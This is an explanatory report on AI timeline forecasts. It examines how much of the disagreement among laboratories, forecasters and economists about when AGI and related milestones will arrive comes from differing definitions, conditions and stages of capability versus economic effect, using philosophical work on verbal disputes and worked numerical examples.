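# AI timelines: how much of the disagreement between expert communities comes from different definitions

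## The dates in dispute and the events they refer to

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some advanced level of ability or of influence on society. Researchers at AI laboratories, economists, policy analysts and professional forecasters publish dates that are years or even decades apart. Most of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of work. The term has no agreed definition, so two forecasters who both write "AGI" may be predicting different events. The gap between their dates may come partly from that difference and partly from a real disagreement about where AI is heading.

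The earliest dates come from people who work at the laboratories or watch them closely. The AI Futures Project is the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. At about the same time, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027", without defining the term. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone could grade that prediction, Lee (2026) compared it with the much later date from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

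*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, collects forecasts from surveys, forecasting platforms and policy studies. Economists mostly give no arrival date. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his co-workers questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a verified record of unusual accuracy). The participants judged three scenarios for AI progress to 2030 and forecast economic growth under each.

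| Forecaster | Forecast made | Date given | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Probably 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues |
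| Nathan Benaich, investor | October 2026 | 2027 | AGI, undefined | Lee |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | 65% by 2028 | AGI, as Legg uses the word | Inc. Russia |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | Within one to two years | AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | Sarma and colleagues |
| Metaculus, a forecasting platform | Early 2026 | Median about 2033 | AGI, as the platform's written criteria define it | Sarma and colleagues |
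| European policy assessment | 2025 | 2030–2040 or earlier | AGI "could plausibly emerge" | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Median 2047 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers, same survey | 2023 | Median 2116 | Full automation of labour (FAOL): every occupation can be fully automated | Sarma and colleagues |
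| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | April–May 2026 | Median 2050 | AI outdoes the top tenth of professionals in non-physical work, at a limited cost | Lee |
| Economists and others, Karger's study | 2026 | None | Economic growth; only AI industry insiders expect more than 4% a year, even with rapid AI progress | Klement |

Almost no two of these forecasts are for the same event. They were also made in different years. The survey median for HLMI fell from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so some of the twenty-year difference between the dates given by the 2023 survey and the AI Futures forecast probably reflects three years of new information.

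The AI Futures dates are among the newest and the least settled. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, all of them expected one in 2027. A report from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, influenced them most. METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though they would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much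 shorter pieces of real work than such forecasts project. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that the evidence points to shorter timelines but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

The group's headline event has changed too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) led with the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for that event had just moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The gap of about a year between November's 2027 and April's mid-2028 understates how far his forecast shifted, because the November date was for replacing every researcher, which requires a more capable AI system than replacing the programmers.

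### Medians and conditions

A full forecast of this kind is a probability distribution over years, including some chance that the event never happens. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives two points on the Metaculus distribution, a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, so 2033 is the median. Legg instead gives a probability for a fixed year, 65% by 2028. Since that is more than half, his median must fall before his 2028 cut-off.

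These distributions usually have a long right tail. One example is Brendan Halstead's forecast for the automated coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The group's model gave a 70% chance of its arrival by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. His median therefore lies before 2030, while a fifth of his probability lies after January 2035 or on the event never happening. In a comment exchange on the AI Futures Project's blog, one contributor attributed the shape to slower growth in computing power and the research workforce in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over more years. With such a tail, the most likely year tends to come before the median, so a forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and 2029 the median without contradiction.

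A scenario, by contrast, describes one path through the distribution in detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The year in the title was never a forecast that all the authors shared. Lifland also points out that every specific claim makes the whole story less likely to come true.

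Most forecasts also rest on conditions that headlines tend to omit. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also urge the industry to pause, and if it did, the absence of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not show that they had been wrong. The AI Futures Project decided only in August to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its members conceded that they had been unclear before then, because their supplementary materials implied an adjustment for slowdowns while some of them explicitly assumed the opposite. The group's older medians are therefore hard to compare with other forecasts, including its own newer ones.

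The AI Impacts survey asks its respondents to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption, which rules out a catastrophe that stops research. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. This last condition looks harmless, but it moves the date. Take a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, an even chance that it comes by 2050. Her overall probability of AGI by 2050 is

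$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4,$$

so 2050 is no longer her median. To reach an overall probability of one half she needs the year by which 62.5% of the conditional distribution has passed (0.5 divided by 0.8), and that year comes later. Someone who compares her conditional 2050 with another person's unconditional 2033 understates the gap between them.

### Capability, deployment and effects on society

Sarma and colleagues sort the milestones into three stages. The first begins when any AI system first has a capability, probably inside the company that built the system. The second is deployment, when people build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. The third begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

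The stages may be years apart. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher and, for legal or strategic reasons, not offer it to anyone. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be right, because the researcher is dating the first stage and the economist is dating the last.

It is less clear whether each would accept the other's forecast. The two dates are consistent only if at least fifteen years can pass between a human-level system and large effects on work. History makes such a gap plausible, since productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues allow that a sufficiently capable AI system might speed up its own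 deployment. A researcher who believes this will expect upheaval in the labour market soon after 2030, and so disagrees with the economist, although the forecast "AGI by 2030" doesn't show it.

Much of the spread among the headline forecasts arises because they refer to different stages. The AI Futures forecasts give dates for a capability, while Karger's participants forecast effects on the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone includes a limit on cost, which brings it closer to practical use, but an expensive system that nobody had yet bought could still meet it. Sarma and colleagues say that computer scientists typically forecast capabilities and economists forecast economic transformation. This is true of the best-known forecasts but not of Karger's study, where AI specialists and economists answered the same questions about growth. The AI specialists expected a larger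 boost, which the choice of stage cannot explain. Klement suspects that they were partly talking up their own industry.

### RAND's verdict on the role of definitions

Sarma and colleagues conclude that ambiguity about definitions drives "some, but not all" of the disagreement. They attribute much of the apparent dispute to different definitions of AGI and to forecasters predicting different stages. They also hold that substantial disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same, and that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

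In a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. The experts disagreed this much even though they all appear to have been forecasting the same event.

Even this event has to be operationalised, or restated as something people can observe. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, that he had prepared with the company's model Claude. The proof has passed a series of independent technical checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, has not yet recognised the problem as solved. Whether "AI solved it" depends on how much help from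 a mathematician the forecaster allows and on whose acceptance counts. Still, such details seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 30% and 81%.

In their RAND publication, Sarma and colleagues do not estimate what share of the disagreement is definitional, and they collected no new data from which to do so. They describe their work as a synthesis of published forecasting literature, not a systematic review. Large language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the text from the lead researcher's outlines, and the human authors revised the drafts and checked every reference. They list the conflation of distinct concepts among the recurring faults they had to correct.

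They still seem to mix up definitions in at least one place. Their summary defines HLMI as machines that outperform humans at every task, as the 2023 survey does. A later chapter defines it as AI that can carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical human, a much lower bar taken from an older survey, and applies that wording to the 2023 results. They also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, but the 2023 survey's milestone requires only that every occupation *can* be fully automated. The 69 years between the survey's medians for HLMI and FAOL therefore cannot be used to measure how long deployment takes.

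The claim that different definitions explain "some, but not all" of the disagreement may well be right, but it still needs testing. That requires surveys in which similar people answer differently worded questions, as well as surveys in which different communities answer the same question.

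## When two forecasts conflict and when only their definitions differ

To estimate how much of the disagreement over AI dates is definitional, we first need to be able to recognise a definitional difference between two forecasts. Philosophers have studied the general problem of verbal disputes, in which people agree about the facts and differ only over which words to use for them.

The best-known example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree, and a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone in the argument knows where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so they can settle it by separating the two meanings.

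In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers defines a verbal dispute in a way that applies well to forecasts. A dispute over a sentence is verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression in the sentence. If a disagreement about the facts also contributes, the dispute is only partly verbal.

The claim "AGI will arrive by 2030" may start a dispute about definitions between one pair of forecasters and a dispute about facts between another. Forecasters can also appear to agree only because they define AGI differently. Two people who both write "AGI by 2030" may have quite different views of the next few years if one expects a system that passes difficult exams and the other expects a system that could run a company. Comparing their headline dates would not reveal this difference.

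Chalmers also counts some disputes as verbal even though both people mean the same thing. Suppose two users of a forecasting platform both take "AGI" to mean whatever meets the platform's written criteria, but one of them has misread the criteria. They are forecasting the same event, and one of them is wrong about what that event is. The dispute is still verbal in Chalmers's broad sense, because rereading the criteria would end it.

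### Banning the word

People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so it is hard to find verbal disputes by comparing definitions. Chalmers proposes a test that avoids the problem, the "method of elimination":

1. Ban the contested word.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary over which the two people still disagree, and which is part of what they were disputing.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a factual dispute close by. If there is none, it was verbal.

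Roughly, a sentence is "part of" the original dispute if settling it would settle the original. If both people came to accept it, they would (if reasonable) both accept the original sentence, and if both came to reject it, they would both reject the original. In Chalmers's examples, people arguing about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his former wife with a knife. But people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree on everything else about Pluto once they drop "planet".

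A researcher might predict "AGI by 2030" and an economist might deny it. Without the word "AGI", the researcher might say that by the end of 2030 some company will have an AI system able to do any job that a person does at a computer. The economist might say that people will still be doing most of the world's computer work at the end of 2030. Each would then have to say whether they accept the other's prediction.

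If each accepts what the other has said, their dispute was verbal. If the economist thinks that no such system will exist by then, they disagree about capability, however they define "AGI". The economist may instead accept that the system will exist but reject the researcher's expectation that firms will hand over most of their computer work before the end of 2030. They then have a factual dispute about the speed of adoption, which they had missed while arguing over "AGI". It was not part of the original dispute, because the researcher would still say "AGI by 2030" even if he changed his mind about adoption.

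Forecasters usually give probabilities, so the test should compare those. If the researcher puts AGI by 2030 at 60% and the economist puts it at 10%, each should give a probability for both of the restated sentences. If their answers match, the difference between 60% and 10% came entirely from their definitions. They should repeat this for more than one year, because two people can agree about the years up to 2030 and still disagree about 2040.

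The restated sentences may contain ambiguous words too. For example, a system "able to do" a job could be one that sometimes succeeds or one that is as reliable as an employee, and the phrase may or may not cover a system that costs more than the employee. Chalmers suggests repeating the procedure and banning these words as well. If both people already have definitions, they can use a shortcut he calls the subscript gambit. They replace "AGI" with "AGI₁" for one definition and "AGI₂" for the other, and each gives a date for both.

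Chalmers argues that if people agree on everything about both events except which one is AGI, they can only be disagreeing about how a community uses a word, which is a matter for linguists or sociologists. He makes an exception where something depends on the word itself, as in laws, contracts and promises. If a bet pays out on the arrival of "AGI", who gets the money depends on what the word means. But two people who agree on all the facts can settle such a bet by agreeing on a definition, without learning anything more about AI.

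Banning the disputed term can hide a real disagreement if the language has no other words for stating it. Chalmers thinks this happens only with very basic concepts, and gives the example of a language whose only moral term is "good". This is seldom a problem with "AGI". The closest case would be someone who uses "AGI" to mean a machine that truly understands the world, but who cannot say what such a machine would do differently from one that doesn't.

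The philosophy paper *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers tend to choose their words with care. The burden seems lighter for AGI forecasts, since some forecasters, including Benaich, have given a date without a definition.

### The test on real disputes

In 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use other software tools as it reasoned. According to *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 was AGI, while other people saw a marginal improvement at best. They were all judging the same model, so a good part of this dispute was probably about what "AGI" means. But the sceptics also thought o3 was unlikely to have much effect in the real world, and people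 can disagree about that forecast without using the word "AGI". Narayanan and Kapoor guess that the two sides had different kinds of work in mind, since a model's general abilities are much closer to practical use in some fields than in others.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That label leads to verbal disputes of its own. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan foresees AI systems that chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to. The post objects that such a system would be AGI, or very nearly. If both sides expect the same system at the same time, their disagreement about timelines is only over what to call it, though they may still disagree about its effects once companies have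 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is a better test because the two sides agreed in advance on what their key term meant. Their joint paper, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, only faster and more cheaply. The median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Kapoor and Narayanan gave no date but did not expect it any time soon.

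The forecasts still conflict if we also avoid the term "strong AGI". Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. If so, nothing that does virtually everything as well as top humans will exist before about 2075, at least four decades after the latest of the three medians. Both sides have agreed on the definition, so different definitions can't explain this gap.

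The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor, Larsen and Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. In the essay, both sides thought it possible that AI would outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither side would have been much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website in 2029. Anyone who applied the test only to forecasts for the next three or four years would have found no conflict and concluded that the whole debate was only about words.

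Even in the near term, the two sides drew different conclusions from the events they agreed on. Kapoor and Narayanan do not think a high score on a software benchmark shows that AI could soon replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* authors accept that a gap exists between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller, and they regard some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI research will be automated.

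### An order that the dates must respect

Often nobody can put both questions to both people, because each has published a forecast of only one event. A simple rule of probability still helps. Suppose that milestone B requires milestone A, so that B cannot happen until A has happened. Then every possible future in which B has happened by a given year is also a future in which A has happened by that year. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ stand for the years in which the two milestones arrive,

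$$P(T_B \le t) \le P(T_A \le t) \quad \text{for every year } t.$$

The chance of B by 2040, for example, cannot exceed the chance of A by 2040, and the median date for B cannot be earlier than the median date for A.

Suppose that an economic transformation requires a human-level AI system. One forecaster gives the system a 60% chance by 2035, and another gives the transformation a 10% chance by 2035. A single person could consistently hold both views. Now suppose that two other forecasters give the system a 30% chance and the transformation a 45% chance by 2040. These forecasts conflict, because anyone who gives the transformation 45% must give the system at least 45%. The two forecasters therefore disagree about the system by at least 15 percentage points, even though only one of them has published a forecast of it.

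Two forecasts can conflict even when their medians are in the right order. One forecaster may give the system a 50% chance by 2035 but only 60% by 2060, because she thinks progress will stall for a long time if current methods fail. Another may give the transformation a 50% chance by 2040 and 75% by 2060. The system's median comes first, but the forecasts conflict in 2060 because the transformation's 75% is higher than the system's 60%.

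If the inequality holds in every year, one person could consistently hold both forecasts, but the two forecasters may still disagree. Someone who expects the transformation in 2060 may expect the system in 2032 or in 2058. The forecasts of RAND's researcher (AGI by 2030) and economist (no major effect on labour until 2045) easily satisfy the inequality, but each may or may not accept the other's date.

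The rule also holds only if B requires A, which is often doubtful. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI can be superhuman in some respects while lacking a toddler's understanding in others, and they think AI will probably transform society long before it matches people in every respect. If A means matching people at everything, B could well come first, so someone can think B more likely than A by 2040 without contradiction. The forecasts must also assume the same conditions. The same person can give B a higher probability than A if the forecast of B assumes no deliberate slowdown and the forecast of A allows for one.

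### How much of a gap is definitional

Suppose that two forecasters, Ann and Ben, have each given dates for two events. For simplicity, treat each date as a single year. (With full probability distributions, the difference between two medians need not equal the median delay.)

| | AI system has the capability | AI has transformed the economy | Lag between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2030 | 2036 | 6 years |
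| Ben | 2038 | 2060 | 22 years |

Ann announces 2030 as the year AI will reach the capability she cares about, while Ben announces 2060 because he is interested in when AI will affect the economy. The public sees a 30-year gap and wants to know how much of it is due to definitions.

One way to find out is to have Ann switch to Ben's milestone. Her date moves from 2030 to 2036, so the change of milestone accounts for 6 years. The other 24 are residual disagreement, since she and Ben are now both dating the economic transformation:

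$$30 = 6 + 24.$$

But Ben could equally well switch to Ann's milestone. His date moves from 2060 to 2038, so the change of milestone accounts for 22 years, and only 8 years of disagreement remain, this time about the capability:

$$30 = 22 + 8.$$

By Ann's beliefs a fifth of the gap is definitional, and by Ben's nearly three quarters. Neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic. The two answers differ by 16 years because Ann and Ben disagree by exactly that much about the lag between the capability and the transformation. The gap really has three components:

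$$30 = 6 + 8 + 16.$$

Of the gap between the two forecasts, six years come from the part of the lag that Ann and Ben both accept, eight from their disagreement about the capability, and sixteen from their disagreement about the lag. An analyst who works from Ben's beliefs counts the sixteen as definitional, and one who works from Ann's counts them as residual. Averaging the two answers would make 14 years definitional, but that splits the sixteen equally only to produce a single number.

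If Ben had expected the same six-year lag as Ann, he would have announced 2044. The gap would have been 14 years, of which 6 were definitional and 8 residual, whichever forecaster switched to the other's definition. So the definitional share of a gap has a single value only when the forecasters agree about the lag.

The sixteen years seem to be part of the residual disagreement, because they concern how fast an economy takes up a new technology. But if Ann and Ben agreed to discuss only the capability, their gap would shrink from 30 years to 8, and they would appear to have resolved most of their dispute even though they still disagreed about the lag as much as before.

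Different milestones can hide a disagreement as well as exaggerate one. Suppose Ann forecasts the transformation for 2036 and Ben forecasts the capability for 2038. They seem to be two years apart, but they disagree by 8 years about the capability and 24 about the transformation. No meaningful percentage of the two-year gap can be attributed to definitions.

Forecasters disagree about the lag between advances in AI capabilities and their economic effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, however quickly its capabilities improve, while *AI 2027* predicts that it will transform the world within about ten years. To work out how much of the gap between two forecasts comes from the lag, a reader needs two dates from each forecaster, one for the capability and one for its effects, but headlines give only one of them.

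### Whether the choice of milestone is itself a claim about the world

There is a serious argument that the choice of milestone isn't a matter of convention, although it has looked like one so far. The argument combines an idea from the philosophy of language with Narayanan and Kapoor's case against AGI as a milestone.

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue that people can use a word in different senses, each say something true, and still disagree. They call such an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation. In one of their examples, two cooks taste a pot of chili. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and each is right by their own standard of spiciness. But Oscar thinks they should use "spicy" in a way that covers this chili, and Callie thinks they shouldn't. Those views are incompatible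 even if neither cook states them.

The next premise is that such a disagreement is worth having when people act on the word. Cooks tend to stop adding spice to a dish that everyone calls spicy, so Callie has a reason to resist the label. Plunkett and Sundell's more serious example is "torture". The United Nations' definition covers any act that inflicts severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. A former US Justice Department definition covered only pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. Two people who know exactly what happens in waterboarding can apply different definitions and still have a great deal to argue about. Chalmers uses the same example and would call the dispute verbal but not *merely* verbal, since much depends on what a community counts as torture.

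The definition of AGI also matters if governments and investors prepare for whatever event is called AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that company leaders have promised AGI within a few years and that the companies' valuations may depend partly on those promises, which gives them a strong incentive to declare that some near-future system qualifies. Some people have also proposed a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

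The last premise is that some events deserve this attention less than others, for reasons that don't depend on how the events are defined. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any capability threshold is such an event. They say the atomic bomb made sense as a goal because nobody could doubt that it had worked and because it changed the world at once. They expect AGI to have neither property.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider whether anyone could tell that AGI had arrived, and they sort definitions of AGI by what each one describes. Some describe AI's effects, such as OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They object that this definition describes the state of the world, not a system that someone could test in a laboratory. For example, an AI system may be unable to replace a medical researcher because society will not let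 it run large experiments on people. Other definitions describe a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, which are very hard to observe. The most common kind relies on behaviour in controlled settings, usually benchmark scores, but developers can build systems that score well without being useful.

They expect no immediate change because companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work before a capability has much economic effect, and governments have to adapt laws. With electricity, computing and the internet, this took decades. They treat catastrophic risk similarly, distinguishing an AI system's capability, which is a property of the system, from its power, which depends on what people allow it to control. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently,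 and that people could recognise AGI, if at all, only in retrospect.

If all these premises hold, choosing a milestone also means taking a position on how soon large effects will follow the first capable system. Someone who forecasts when that system will arrive, and asks governments to prepare for that date, assumes that the effects will follow soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption. An economist who instead forecasts when the transformation will happen sides with them, perhaps unintentionally.

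Some of these premises are less secure than others. *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, by Marques, argues that a negotiation over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. If she is right, an argument over the meaning of "AGI" does not show that two forecasters disagree about anything deeper. The claim that no threshold brings sudden effects is also a forecast, and it rests largely on an analogy with earlier technologies. None of those could take over the tasks that people would otherwise have moved on to, or help with its own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI might come to improve itself without limit, with some sudden effects, but they doubt it and note that a system could meet most definitions of AGI without being close to that point. In the joint essay, they also accept that the result would not be normal if companies developed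 *and deployed* strong AGI within a decade.

Two people can disagree about which event matters while agreeing on when each will happen. Suppose both expect the capable system in 2030 and the economic transformation in 2055. One wants to reserve "AGI" for the system so that governments prepare early, while the other wants to reserve it for the transformation because earlier dates cause needless alarm. Both may have good reasons, but their forecasts are the same, so they could not bet against each other on either date and neither can turn out to be the better forecaster.

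Plunkett and Sundell's own account supports the reply, since they separate the immediate topic of a dispute from people's reasons for entering it. In their example, a couple argues about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy, but the argument is still about Subarus. Similarly, the immediate topic of an argument over "AGI" may be how to use the word, even if the people involved care mainly about regulation or investment.

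When we compare dates, a difference of milestone counts as definitional, however important the choice of milestone may be. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about the speed of diffusion counts as residual disagreement, because it conflicts with other people's forecasts of the lag. In the example, it corresponds to the sixteen years between Ann and Ben. The rest of their argument is about what people should pay attention to. It says that governments should plan for the spread of AI through the economy and not for the day a laboratory first builds a certain system, which anyone can state without the word "AGI".

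In practice the parts are harder to separate, because people's beliefs about the lag probably influence which milestone they choose. Someone who expects the economy to change within months of a breakthrough has little reason to distinguish the two events and can date the breakthrough, while someone who expects decades of slow adoption has a strong reason to date the effects. If this is right, forecasters who give early capability dates will tend to expect short lags, and those who give late economic dates will tend to expect long ones, as with Ann and Ben.

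Narayanan and Kapoor regard any form of AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and they think developers could build the strong form only through long interaction with the real world. They would therefore reject the question of when a laboratory will first have such a system and how long its effects will then take, so one of the four dates needed to split the gap is missing. No survey can supply it, however carefully worded. Both sides could still say in which year they expect AI to first outperform people in nearly every job, and their answers would be decades apart.

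## Capability milestones: what AI laboratories forecast

AI laboratories mostly forecast when a system will first reach some level of capability, but they disagree on what that level is, and a single company may use more than one definition. In 2026, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, collected short definitions of AGI. Her list has two from OpenAI, one about outperforming people at most economically valuable work and one about systems "generally smarter than humans". Google DeepMind's definition covers *most* cognitive tasks, while its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, requires *all* human cognitive capabilities. If one ordinary human ability turns out to be very hard for machines, AI could meet those two definitions many years apart.

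Toner explains why differences between definitions used to matter less. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a preschool child to that of a PhD graduate, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Real systems are "jagged", far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look easier, so a system may meet one definition long before it meets the next. Differences in definition therefore probably account for more of the disagreement now than when every version of AGI was far off.

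### The milestones and their tests

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates two requirements in this definition: the system must be good at many kinds of work and must do that work without a person directing every step. The charter leaves open whether "most" economically valuable work is measured in jobs, hours or wages, and whether physical work counts.

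The charter is also unclear about whether the systems must be doing the work or only be able to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor read it as describing AI's effects on the world. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition, but they write "capable of performing" and say that they mean measurable performance on tasks, not economic transformation. Under their definition, trials against human workers in a wide range of occupations would be enough to show that AGI had arrived, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's reading would require results from real workplaces.

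Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do remotely. It has no body but can direct robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and its owner can run millions of copies at many times human speed. Amodei sets no formal test, though his examples include proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge prepared with Claude comes close to the first example, but a mathematician took part. Powerful AI can exist in Amodei's sense even if nobody buys or uses it.

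Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a scale instead of a single threshold in *Levels of AGI* (2023). As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, the scale separates the breadth of a system's abilities from its level of performance. A general system is "emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person, and "competent" if it matches at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The "expert" and "virtuoso" levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper suggests that the competent level best fits what people had usually meant by AGI. Its definition doesn't require deployment, so a demonstration would be enough, but the paper leaves open which tasks the demonstration should include.

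*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors, comes closer to providing a test. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using a psychological theory of human intelligence, it divides those abilities into ten domains, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing, and the storage of long-term memories. Each domain is worth 10%, and AGI requires the full 100%. The score does not take into account how much a system is used in the economy. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with nothing for storing long-term memories. The total can mislead when weakness in one domain limits the usefulness of the others, since a system that scored 90% but had no lasting memory would forget everything it learned in its first week at work.

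OpenAI has also set two research milestones. Its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* defined an "automated research intern" as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had already reached this milestone. Its next target, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would carry out larger projects on its own. Both milestones involve work inside one company, so outsiders depend on OpenAI's account of whether it has reached them.

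The AI Futures Project, which forecasts what laboratories will build but is not one itself, defines both the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher by an AI company's preference for AI over human staff. The company does not have to lay anyone off. But it could hardly know its preference without having used the system heavily, so these milestones probably involve deployment, though only within the AI industry. The group defines its top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) in a more familiar way, by comparison with human experts.

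| Milestone | What would show it | Does it require use in the economy? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | OpenAI's measurements of research tasks that take a person days | No |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Larger research projects that AI completes on its own | No |
| Automated coder | An AI company values AI above all its human programmers | Only inside an AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company prefers AI researchers alone to the best humans without AI | Only inside an AI company |
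| TED-AI | Comparison with top experts at virtually all tasks | No |
| Amodei's powerful AI | No fixed test; Nobel-level work in most relevant fields | No |
| DeepMind's competent AGI | Median skilled performance on a broad set of non-physical tasks, not yet specified | No |
| Hendrycks and co-authors' AGI | 100% across ten cognitive domains | No |
| OpenAI's charter AGI | Trials against workers, or results from workplaces, depending on the reading | Disputed |

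Some of these milestones have a clear order. The automated coder should come no later than the superhuman AI researcher, because a company that can replace all its researchers with AI presumably no longer needs human programmers for that research. The superhuman AI researcher should come no later than TED-AI, since a system that beats top experts at virtually everything should beat them at AI research. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts fit this order. OpenAI's intern should also come before its automated researcher.

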